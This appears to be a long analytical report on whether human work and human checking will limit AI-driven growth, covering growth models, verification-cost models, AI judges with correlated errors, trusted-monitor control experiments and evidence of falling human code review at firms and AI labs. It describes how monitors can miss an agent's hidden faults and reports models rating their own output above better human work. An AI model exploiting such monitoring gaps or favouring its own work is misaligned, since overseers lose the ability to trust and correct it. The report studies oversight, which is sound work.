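The simulations also cover three possibilities for the last human tasks: machines eventually take over all of them, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share keeps shrinking without reaching zero. Full automation produces explosive growth, while keeping 3% of tasks human eventually lowers growth to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. Yet in the slower simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth statistics from that period would be almost no help in predicting which path the economy was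 on.

The slower simulation also sits very close to the edge. For the version in which the human share dwindles without reaching zero, Jones and Tonetti derive a number Φ that is roughly

Φ = (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

where h is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity at their tasks (0.5%), x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's initial growth rate (3%). Growth explodes if Φ is above one. Private business, where x is 1.7%, has a Φ of just under one. The computer industry, where x is about 4%, has a Φ of about two. By this formula, private business would cross the line if x rose to 1.75%. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, with everything else unchanged, would take Φ to 1.3. An explosion could still be many decades away, but its eventual absence depends on very small differences in the inputs.

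Jones and Tonetti label the paper preliminary, and the simulated figures have already changed. Growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040 in the March paper, but 13% in the fast case in Jones's slides from May.

### The case for much faster growth

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the paper as an account of the past but doubts that we can learn much about AI from it. An economist could have built the same model ten years ago, because nothing in it is specific to AI.

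Part of the objection is that companies can direct research at whatever task is holding them back, whereas the model assumes that new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Cost disease makes such research more attractive. If home care for the elderly grew to take up a third of all spending because everything else had become cheap, whoever automated it would earn a fortune.

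Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a kind of AI labour that companies can accumulate through investment. The human workforce grows slowly however much a company spends, but a company can run more copies of an agent by buying more computing power. Formally this adds little, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people completely at any task, but it changes how tasks are automated. Past machines took over tasks one at a time, so building a combine harvester that could thresh did not help automate typing. A digital worker that learns general skills could become good enough for thousands of tasks in the same year, which a curve fitted to the years since 1950 would not predict.

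Computer work already shows some sign of this. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent now succeeds at a share of freelance projects equal to about 40% of those that no agent could do thirteen months earlier. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti have machines taking over only about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year, even in the computer industry. Firms still have to reorganise before they can use what agents can do, so test scores don't measure adoption. But the gap between these rates is large enough to cast doubt on the assumption that AI will spread at the pace of earlier machines.

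In July 2026, the blog Bayesian Investor took the argument further, accepting that weak links will limit growth after 2030 but predicting that most of them won't be human labour. Energy, for example, could run short. Its author expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around the end of this decade and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, σ hardly matters to the value of human work once robots reach that level, because the scarce tasks no longer need people. Jones and Tonetti's data also end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

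That forecast depends entirely on the robots. The author believes Jones's model would produce similar growth from these assumptions, but doesn't run it.

Other economists have modelled what happens if AI does take over all the work. Aghion and colleagues show that once machines can do everything needed to produce goods, the economy can grow by building more machines, so the supply of workers no longer limits it. Growth then speeds up as technology improves. If machines also do all the research, each discovery can speed up the next, and output in the model becomes infinite in a finite time, provided new ideas don't become too hard to find as knowledge accumulates. Trammell and Korinek review this literature and conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

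A more recent paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), simulates an economy far from full automation, in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Growth still becomes explosive within six years, because better software speeds up research elsewhere and higher output pays for still more research. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The simulation is simple and assumes that AI can do all software research, but it shows that a large amount of remaining human work doesn't guarantee slow growth.

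### How the economists answer

Economists who expect slower growth reply that research has weak links too. Benjamin Jones (2025), who co-wrote the 2019 chapter with Aghion, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. A drug company with a million AI chemists still has to wait for patients to complete a trial. Charles Jones makes a similar point about mathematics, where computers invert matrices very quickly but somebody has to decide which matrix to invert. That example is weaker now that AI agents can choose much of their own work for days at a time.

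History also supports the economists' view. Conversable Economist recounts that average US income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Each of those technologies must have seemed likely to change the pace at the time. Jones's slides add the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after a successful demonstration in 2005. Companies had strong incentives to direct research at driving, so Coey's point about incentives doesn't establish how long a difficult task will take to automate.

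But history offers little evidence about the case that worries the critics most, because no earlier technology could do nearly every kind of mental work or help design its own successor. Jones doesn't rule that case out. He says in his summary that growth could explode, "but slowly", and that the final change would be no smaller if it took thirty years instead of five.

Some limits would remain even if AI did all the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that ten times as many researchers help only if they can all do useful work at the same time. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Automating research would probably still cause an explosion in technology, but the explosion could come later than the standard models predict. Aghion and colleagues add that the easiest discoveries may already have been made,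 and that AI can't overcome the second law of thermodynamics.

These replies are good reasons to expect slower growth, but not to expect that people will keep a role. An AI company waiting for a power station or a six-month experiment waits just as long whether or not it employs any humans. Bayesian Investor and the economists could both be right about weak links, since energy could slow growth after 2030 while human labour matters less every year.

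On the evidence so far, essential tasks do seem to have restrained growth in the past, as the economists argue, but the critics have the better case about how quickly AI is learning to do computer work. Neither side has much evidence on how long it will take to automate the last essential human tasks, which in these models matters more in the long run than any estimate of σ.

### Doing a task is different from deciding

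All these models treat human work as a set of tasks, and a firm keeps a person on a task only if a machine costs more or can't do it. The models don't represent a law that requires a doctor to sign, a board that refuses to give up its vote, or a person who does the work without having any say in it.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. People could do most of these jobs while AI decided nearly everything around them. An agent could choose which patients a care worker visits and for how long, or which buildings an electrician rewires and in what order. The economy would grow slowly because care workers and electricians were scarce. They might be very well paid,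 but they would still have little influence over how the hospital or the building company used its money.

An economy could also grow at 10% a year with people still making its most important decisions, provided they made them quickly and there weren't too many. In the formula above, automating work with a tiny cost share, such as the hospital board's vote on a scanner, barely changes output, even if AI does the work perfectly. An economist measuring the gains from automation could safely ignore the board, however much its vote mattered to the purchase.

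Slow growth and a high share of income going to labour can both result from a shortage of people to carry out decisions that AI has made, so neither is evidence that people are still in charge.

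## Can people check AI decisions fast enough?

People can end up with more checking to do as AI takes over their other tasks. If a hospital's AI agents make ten times as many decisions, people have ten times as many to check, unless the hospital checks a smaller share or gives the checking to machines. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the time people have for checking to become the main limit on useful AI work.

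### What a check costs

Their model gives every task two costs. The cost of automating it is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

where H measures how complicated the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the firm's private data. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the delay before the truth comes out, and S is the expert's stock of experience. More computing power and data keep making automation cheaper, but neither appears in the second formula.

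The delay matters most. A unit test, which runs a small piece of code and compares the answer with the right one, might take a minute. A ten-year investment takes about five million minutes to show whether it was a good idea, so verifying it with the same expert costs about five million times as much. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because the expert is responsible all that time for a mistake that hasn't surfaced yet, even though nobody pays the expert to watch the investment for ten years. They divide by experience because a seasoned investor can often spot a bad deal before it fails.

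Experience makes checking cheaper only if wages rise more slowly than experience. If an expert with twice the experience earns nearly three times as much, each check costs about 40% more. Catalini and colleagues call this a "verification cost disease".

The formula probably exaggerates AI's disadvantage, because it includes verification only when AI does the task, even though the delay is the same when a person picks the investment. Pension funds can't verify a human manager's ten-year bets in advance either, so they rely on the manager's record and limit what the manager may buy. But AI agents have short track records and can make far more ten-year bets than any human manager could.

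In the paper's model, better monitoring can shorten the time it takes to check AI decisions, although MIT Sloan's press release about the paper, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), describes that time as fixed by biology. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose recording which pieces of AI reasoning an expert has validated, so that later users don't have to repeat the work. For example, twenty hospitals could equally split the cost of one engineer's review of how an agent compares scanners, but they could rely on it only while new purchases resembled the ones the engineer had in mind.

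Catalini and colleagues don't fit their model to data or estimate any of these costs, and their graphs are illustrations. The model is useful for seeing which way each force pushes, but not for estimating what share of today's work people can afford to check.

### Four zones of work

In the model, a firm automates a task when AI costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to verify the result when a check costs less than the firm's budget for that task. These two conditions divide all work into four zones.

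| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone, such as code with good tests | Runaway risk zone, such as a ten-year investment plan |
| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human artisan zone, such as rewiring a room that an inspector can test | Pure tacit zone, such as making peace between two departments |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This gap can be zero even when nobody is checking AI's work, as would happen if AI could do half of all tasks and people could check only the other half. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the size of the runaway risk zone is the better measure of danger.

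Tasks can move between zones. In the Farsight interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says that software shows the effects of AI first because it has the fastest feedback and the most automatic tests. He expects legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage to follow as their results become easier to track and grade.

### Why a firm might not wait

A hospital's scanner order needs a signature, but someone can sign it even if nobody has checked the agent's comparison of the bids. The paper's most important claim is that expensive verification doesn't have to stop firms from using AI, because they may deploy it unchecked.

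Suppose an agent makes a bad decision one time in a hundred, and each bad decision does $20,000 of damage. Checking each decision costs $50 and would catch the bad ones. The expected damage is $200 per decision, so checking is worthwhile for society. But if the firm bears only a tenth of the damage and its customers bear the rest, the firm's expected loss is $20 per decision, and it saves an average of $30 per decision by not checking. Skipping checks is more tempting when the damage takes a long time to appear, because the manager responsible may have left by then.

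Catalini and colleagues call the resulting hidden damage a "Trojan Horse" externality. It grows with the number of agents, the share of their work that nobody verifies, and how far the agents have drifted from what people wanted. Firms would be willing to spend more on checks if they had to pay for more of the damage.

Verification slows AI only where a firm chooses or is forced to wait for it. Otherwise, the shortage of checkers affects how reliable AI's decisions are, but not how many it makes.

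The model understates the temptation to skip human checks because it counts unverified AI work as adding nothing to useful output, even when the work is correct. This assumption is part of the reason human checking limits output in the model. In practice, correct work is useful whether or not anyone has checked it. The more often agents are right, the less a firm loses by skipping the check and the harder it is to justify the expert's salary.

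### How expertise could run down

People mostly learn to check work by having done it. In the simplest version of the model, experience changes each year by

practice − d × S

where practice includes both real work and simulated exercises, and d is the share of existing experience that fades or retires. Experience eventually settles at practice divided by d.

If AI takes over 80% of the routine work that used to train people and nothing else trains them, experience eventually falls to a fifth of its old level, and each check costs five times as much at the same wage. But if 5% of experience disappears each year, it takes about 14 years to fall halfway to that level. A law firm that stopped hiring juniors today would still have plenty of experienced partners in 2030, so it might conclude that it had never needed the juniors.

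Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop". As evidence, they cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. That finding fits the claim that AI reduces entry-level hiring, but it doesn't show that the experts of the 2030s will be worse at checking AI decisions. It will be years before anyone can measure that.

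As a remedy, they propose simulated practice, in which AI gives trainees difficult cases much faster than a normal career would. But they argue that if a simulator could reproduce every feature of a job, AI could learn the job from it too, so simulation can bring people up to the edge of existing knowledge but not beyond it.

Senior experts face a different problem, the "Codifier's Curse". Whenever a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the correction helps train the next model to draft contracts without the lawyer. Lawyers as a group might be better off refusing to make corrections, but any lawyer who refuses alone loses the fee, and a competitor makes the corrections instead.

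The same corrections could also train a machine to do the checking, which would ease the shortage. Catalini and colleagues define verification as the checking that still needs people, and count any check a machine can perform as ordinary execution. Verification therefore stays human by definition, however much checking machines take over. The practical question is how much checking still needs people.

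### How far apart can the checks be?

People don't have to check every step. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, provided the earlier steps were right. The chance that L steps in a row are all right is p^L. If that chance must be at least τ, the longest run the agent can make between checks is

L = ln τ / ln p

rounded down. *The Ineliminable Anchor* uses this formula to decide where to put checkpoints.

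| Chance that each step is right | Longest run if τ = 0.5 | Longest run if τ = 0.9 | Longest run if τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

If errors become ten times rarer, agents can run about ten times as many steps between checks. With a target of 0.9, a million steps a month would need 100,000 checks at a reliability of 0.99 and about 9,500 at 0.999. But if better agents also lead the firm to run ten times as many steps, the number of checks returns to roughly its original level.

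Longer runs also save less time than the table indicates if the checker has to read every step, because reviewing 105 steps at once takes about as long as reviewing them in ten batches. The saving comes when the checker can judge the final result without retracing the agent's steps, as in the chains of AI work that Demirer and colleagues modelled.

How long an agent can run unchecked depends as much on the reliability required as on the agent. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. If errors arrive at a steady rate, an agent that can finish an eight-hour task half the time can run for only about seven minutes at 99% reliability. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, allow a rough test of this assumption. A steady error rate would make the task length for 50% success 3.1 times the length for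 80%, and the measured lengths of about 55 and 20 minutes give a ratio of 2.75.

The benefit of checkpoints also depends on how reliably checkers fix errors. If p is 0.99 and a 100-step job is checked after every ten steps, the chance that at least one checkpoint lets an error through is at most 1% when checkers fix 99% of faulty ten-step runs, and at most 18% when they fix only 80%.

Someone also has to estimate p. To be 95% confident that an agent is right at least 999 times in 1,000, a tester needs to check about 3,000 steps and find no errors. For 9,999 times in 10,000, the tester needs to check about 30,000. The tested steps have to resemble the real work, and the tester has to know the right answers. This is manageable for code and nearly impossible for ten-year investments, so the formula is least useful where Catalini and colleagues expect the most trouble.

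### Does some human reference always remain?

*The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that an AI system can't always certify itself, however capable it becomes. Two runs might leave identical records even though the system kept to its goal in one and departed from it in the other. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help.

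For instance, an agent might update a program through an alias that points to the wrong server, and its log would look exactly like the log of a correct update. Invented references cause the same difficulty, since nobody can tell from a paper's text whether the works it cites exist. Early in 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 reportedly cited a work that didn't exist.

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. The monitor lacks information, but a person doesn't have to supply it. A program can look up a reference in a library catalogue or verify the server's identity. A human who read only the log would lack the same information as the monitor.

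A second proof in the paper, which draws on Alan Turing's work on the limits of computation, shows that no program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether the system will keep its goal forever. This is a good reason to keep checking a system while it runs, but a limited one, because a program can check any fixed number of steps by simulating them. The proof also gives no reason to think that people could certify that a system will keep its goal forever.

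The authors concede that where machines can verify every output, checks during the run can fall almost to zero, and that the distance between checks grows without limit as p approaches one. They still claim that people must keep authority over the goal, but this claim doesn't rest on either proof, and a board could exercise that authority once a year. Even if the argument is right, it gives no reason to expect human checking to slow AI down.

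### When checking is almost free

Mathematics has gone furthest in removing people from routine checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a human or AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. This works however long the proof is, even if no human could follow it, and costs little more than the electricity. Catalini and colleagues use mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples of "easy verification", where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the machine found it. Their example of the opposite is thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

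A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people wanted. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because those can't be negative. A theorem that uses subtraction carelessly can therefore be true only because of this rule. Similarly, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proven to meet it.

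Reading a statement of what a program must do takes far less time than reading the proof that the program does it, and one reading can cover every later run. This human input therefore hardly slows AI, but whoever writes the statement decides what counts as success.

However, few decisions have a statement that precise. A hospital could prove that its purchasing agent never exceeds a spending limit, but to prove that the agent bought a good scanner, it would first have to define "good" mathematically. The radiographers' opinion of the software would probably be the first thing left out of that definition.

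### Can AI check AI?

When there is nothing precise to check an AI's work against, the cheapest checker is another AI. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) points out that a reviewer given only the code can compare it only with itself and can't know what the customer intended. Catalini and colleagues warn that as computing gets cheaper, AI checks will cost less than human ones, so firms will appear to verify more while missing errors that the checking AI shares with the AI it checks. They assume in their model that this makes agents drift from human intentions much faster, but they don't measure how much faster.

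Two reviewers help most when they miss different things. If each independently misses 8% of errors, only 0.64% get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 8% still get through.

Current models fall between those extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI judges pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Judges from three companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At that correlation, two judges who each err 8% of the time are both wrong in nearly 5% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

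Hossain and colleagues convert this into a number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

By this measure, the three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five smaller models, each with two sets of instructions, are equivalent to 3.5. On a second set of questions, about which answers were safer, the three leading models were right only 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote did slightly worse, at 68%.

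Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If a label is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and they will all appear to have made the same error. This matters most for judges that are right more than 90% of the time, because a few bad labels could account for a large part of their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of random label mistakes on the ten weaker judges and found it small, but that result may not hold for the stronger ones.

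Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When the researchers used one model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

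Changing the type of checker may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one AI judge of a cheaper type. Looking for contradictions catches some mistakes even when the right answer is unknown, since a model that asserts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. But models that share a consistent error don't contradict themselves or one another, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains.

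AI review is still useful. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers proved that pieces of AI-written code had security flaws, then simply asked the models to review their own code. The models recognised 70 of the 89 flawed pieces and missed 19, a good result for a check that takes almost no effort.

A review by a different model can catch more errors than a second review by the model that wrote the material. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. This combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also couldn't verify some of the records from the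 same-model reviews.

The best comparison with human checkers comes from science. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But two AI reviewers raised the same points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. An editor choosing only one reviewer might do better with the AI, but an editor who already has two AI reports would probably learn more from a person than from a third AI.

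### Checking the checkers

People can oversee more decisions by auditing a random sample of those the machines have approved. If 1% of approved decisions are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one bad decision, whether the agents made ten thousand decisions or ten million. Because the sample also gives evidence about the decisions nobody checked, human checking doesn't have to grow in step with AI's output. Catalini and colleagues agree that firms will have to sample, but their model treats the decisions outside the sample as unverified. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a weaker, trusted model and a small number of human audits made a stronger, untrusted model safer to use.

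Sampling measures how often agents go wrong, but it doesn't catch every mistake. If 1% of ten million decisions are bad, nearly all of those 100,000 bad decisions will fall outside a sample of 300. A sample that size would also almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million disaster. Auditors also need to be able to recognize bad decisions. They can check 300 glove purchases in a few days, but for 300 ten-year investments made this year, they can only question the reasoning now and won't have the results until 2036.

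## What has happened where AI already does most of the work?

Software companies and AI laboratories rarely need outside legal approval or physical labor before AI's work takes effect. A change to a program goes live once the company merges it into the shared code, and the company decides who or what must review it first. These workplaces therefore show how much checking and judgment can limit AI.

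### One company's doubled output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

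The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them. He and colleagues estimated how much of the increase came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its old level as they used it more. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once in early 2026, so it's unclear from the data whether AI caused it.

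Developers chose when to start, and other statistical methods give smaller effects, so the 1.5 figure is uncertain too. But developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Work piled up at review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It added reviewers, relaxed review and automated it within the same few months.

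| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Careful human review fell as a share of pull requests but rose in absolute terms, because the total tripled. The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

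If the company had kept its old standards and workload per reviewer, it could have handled only about 1.5 times as many pull requests, and human review would have been a severe bottleneck. But nobody outside the company required those standards, and AI review overtook human review within months of the chief technology officer's announcement.

Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than similar-sized ones by the same author. He et al. also found that the queue for careful review never returned to its earlier speed. Near the end of the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead.

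The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. That is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that the missing human reviews had been unnecessary. Because there were three times as many pull requests, the total number of reverts still rose substantially. People also mostly revert changes whose faults they notice quickly. Revert data is therefore less likely to reflect the delayed damage that Catalini, Hui and Wu worry about in their model of verification costs, such as a security hole or tangled code that is harder to change next year.

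Wider evidence on quality is less reassuring. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked greater AI use to more frequent rollbacks and patches after release. This is a reason not to assume that other companies would match the revert rate in He's study, although it doesn't prove that AI caused the faults.

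The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI. It set no limit on AI spending, and the monthly bill for Claude Code, its main coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the rise was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Fewer people reading the code

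Other projects have relaxed review too, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. It counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than the author had formally reviewed it. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI.

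That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users of AI account for much of it. Among contributors whom the paper classes as "fleet operators" of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI use was traceable in only 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. Some of the code counted as human was therefore probably AI-written too, which makes the comparison less reliable.

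*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source software, about two-thirds of pull requests written by a person with AI came from contributors with no ownership of the code. Projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Most pull requests written with AI closed without any explicit review, but some of those changes may have been trivial, so the missing reviews don't necessarily mean that anyone was careless.

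AI code review relieves some of the pressure on human reviewers but doesn't remove it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and between 13% and 23% let it generate review comments autonomously. The interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they have too many changes to read, but the survey provides no evidence that adopting it solves this problem.

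### From written code to software people use

A merged change may still be far from reaching customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied these later stages in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined public records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on their use of AI. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who hadn't, before and after the first group started.

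Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with a developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Quartz (2026) reports that releases rose by 20% while lines of code rose by 741%. By either account, most of the increase in code written did not carry through to releases.

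Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks, and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, slightly lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If coding is one input in the earlier formula and the remaining human work is the other, with equal weights, then multiplying coding by 2.8 raises output by 24%, and making it infinitely fast raises output by 26%. On those assumptions, even perfect coding agents would add almost nothing more unless AI also took over some of the later work.

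But a queue for human attention is only one possible reason for the gap. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people also write more prototypes and small tools that they never mean to release. Commits would then rise much faster than releases even if nobody were waiting for a reviewer. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms that found the same gap, but either explanation could produce it. The study by He provides more direct evidence of a queue because it recorded the number of reviewers and how long changes spent in review.

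Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. Even if a software company ships more by automating its reviews, it may therefore still be limited by how much time customers spend using apps, which is outside its control.

### What the AI laboratories measured

Building AI involves writing a lot of software, but researchers also have to choose questions, design experiments and decide which results to believe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published figures on how much of this work AI now does. The figures appear to conflict, largely because they measure different things.

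In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as in 2021–2025. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, though it called the research significantly faster. Both can be true if coding is a limited part of the job. A researcher who spends a third of the week coding and becomes eight times as fast at it finishes the week's work only about 1.4 times as fast.

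Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising. This means Claude directed that work as well as helping to carry it out. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may not accurately measure how much the human supervisors contributed.

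The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an earlier test in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test shows improvement at a task people had largely kept for themselves, but someone had already picked out the difficult points, and finding them is part of the skill.

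Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI completed 91.3% of the code changes inside DeepMind as of September. Only 11.9% of requests to merge code were "fully autonomous", meaning that DeepMind counted fewer than three rounds of human instructions. Huxiu concludes that the other 88.1% still needed people to set the direction, correct the AI or rewrite important parts.

The definition supports a weaker conclusion. A request that needed three short corrections would be among the 88.1%, while one that needed two long and crucial instructions would count as autonomous. The count also doesn't show how much time the instructions took. It can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, because Anthropic might describe work as led by Claude even if a person stepped in three times.

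Figures for overall speed are the most useful for judging the bottleneck. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and that the company attributed its latest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

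In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that AI now helps design, tune and debug new models and generate their training data.

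Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to compare with the October report's, and four variants of one model family in five weeks don't show that research has sped up. The two statements may not contradict each other. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory could need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. Progress may also have sped up after September, when DeepMind's published coding figures end. The report's measurement deserves more weight than the interview, but only for the period it covers.

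People probably aren't the only reason for the lack of acceleration. Huxiu points out that training a large model takes months and that expanding a data centre depends on chip deliveries and construction. The companies' figures don't separate these delays from time spent waiting for a person.

People are also giving up some control over the chips a laboratory already has. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents control part of the computing power DeepMind uses to develop its next models. Deciding which experiments get scarce chips is closer to a research director's work than a programmer's. At least some of the judging and authorising has therefore moved to AI, although Kavukcuoglu says people will continue to oversee the process.

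### Untested ideas and unusable reports

In most other sciences, testing an idea takes more than a computer. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

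AI can help scientists even when their backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and AI raises the number it produces from ten to twenty. The backlog grows by ten a year and the number of results stays the same, but the scientists can now test the best ten of twenty. How much they gain depends on how well they choose. The survey doesn't show how well they choose, or whether they spent the seven saved hours testing hypotheses or thinking up more.

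AI also chose poorly when Epoch AI tested six models on Epoch's own office work in November, and none of them met the standard for staff. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

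Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. So Epoch could give the models some work that it might otherwise pay an outsider to do, but its staff would still have to decide what the analysis meant and whether to publish it.

The models also rated their own output above better human work. This matters beyond Epoch because a company short of human reviewers will be tempted to let a model choose between drafts. If the model favours its own, the company could replace good human work with worse AI work while its automated scores improve. The bias is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's 26%, though preferring one's own report is a different mistake from overrating one's share of a project.

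### Why some bottlenecks moved faster than others

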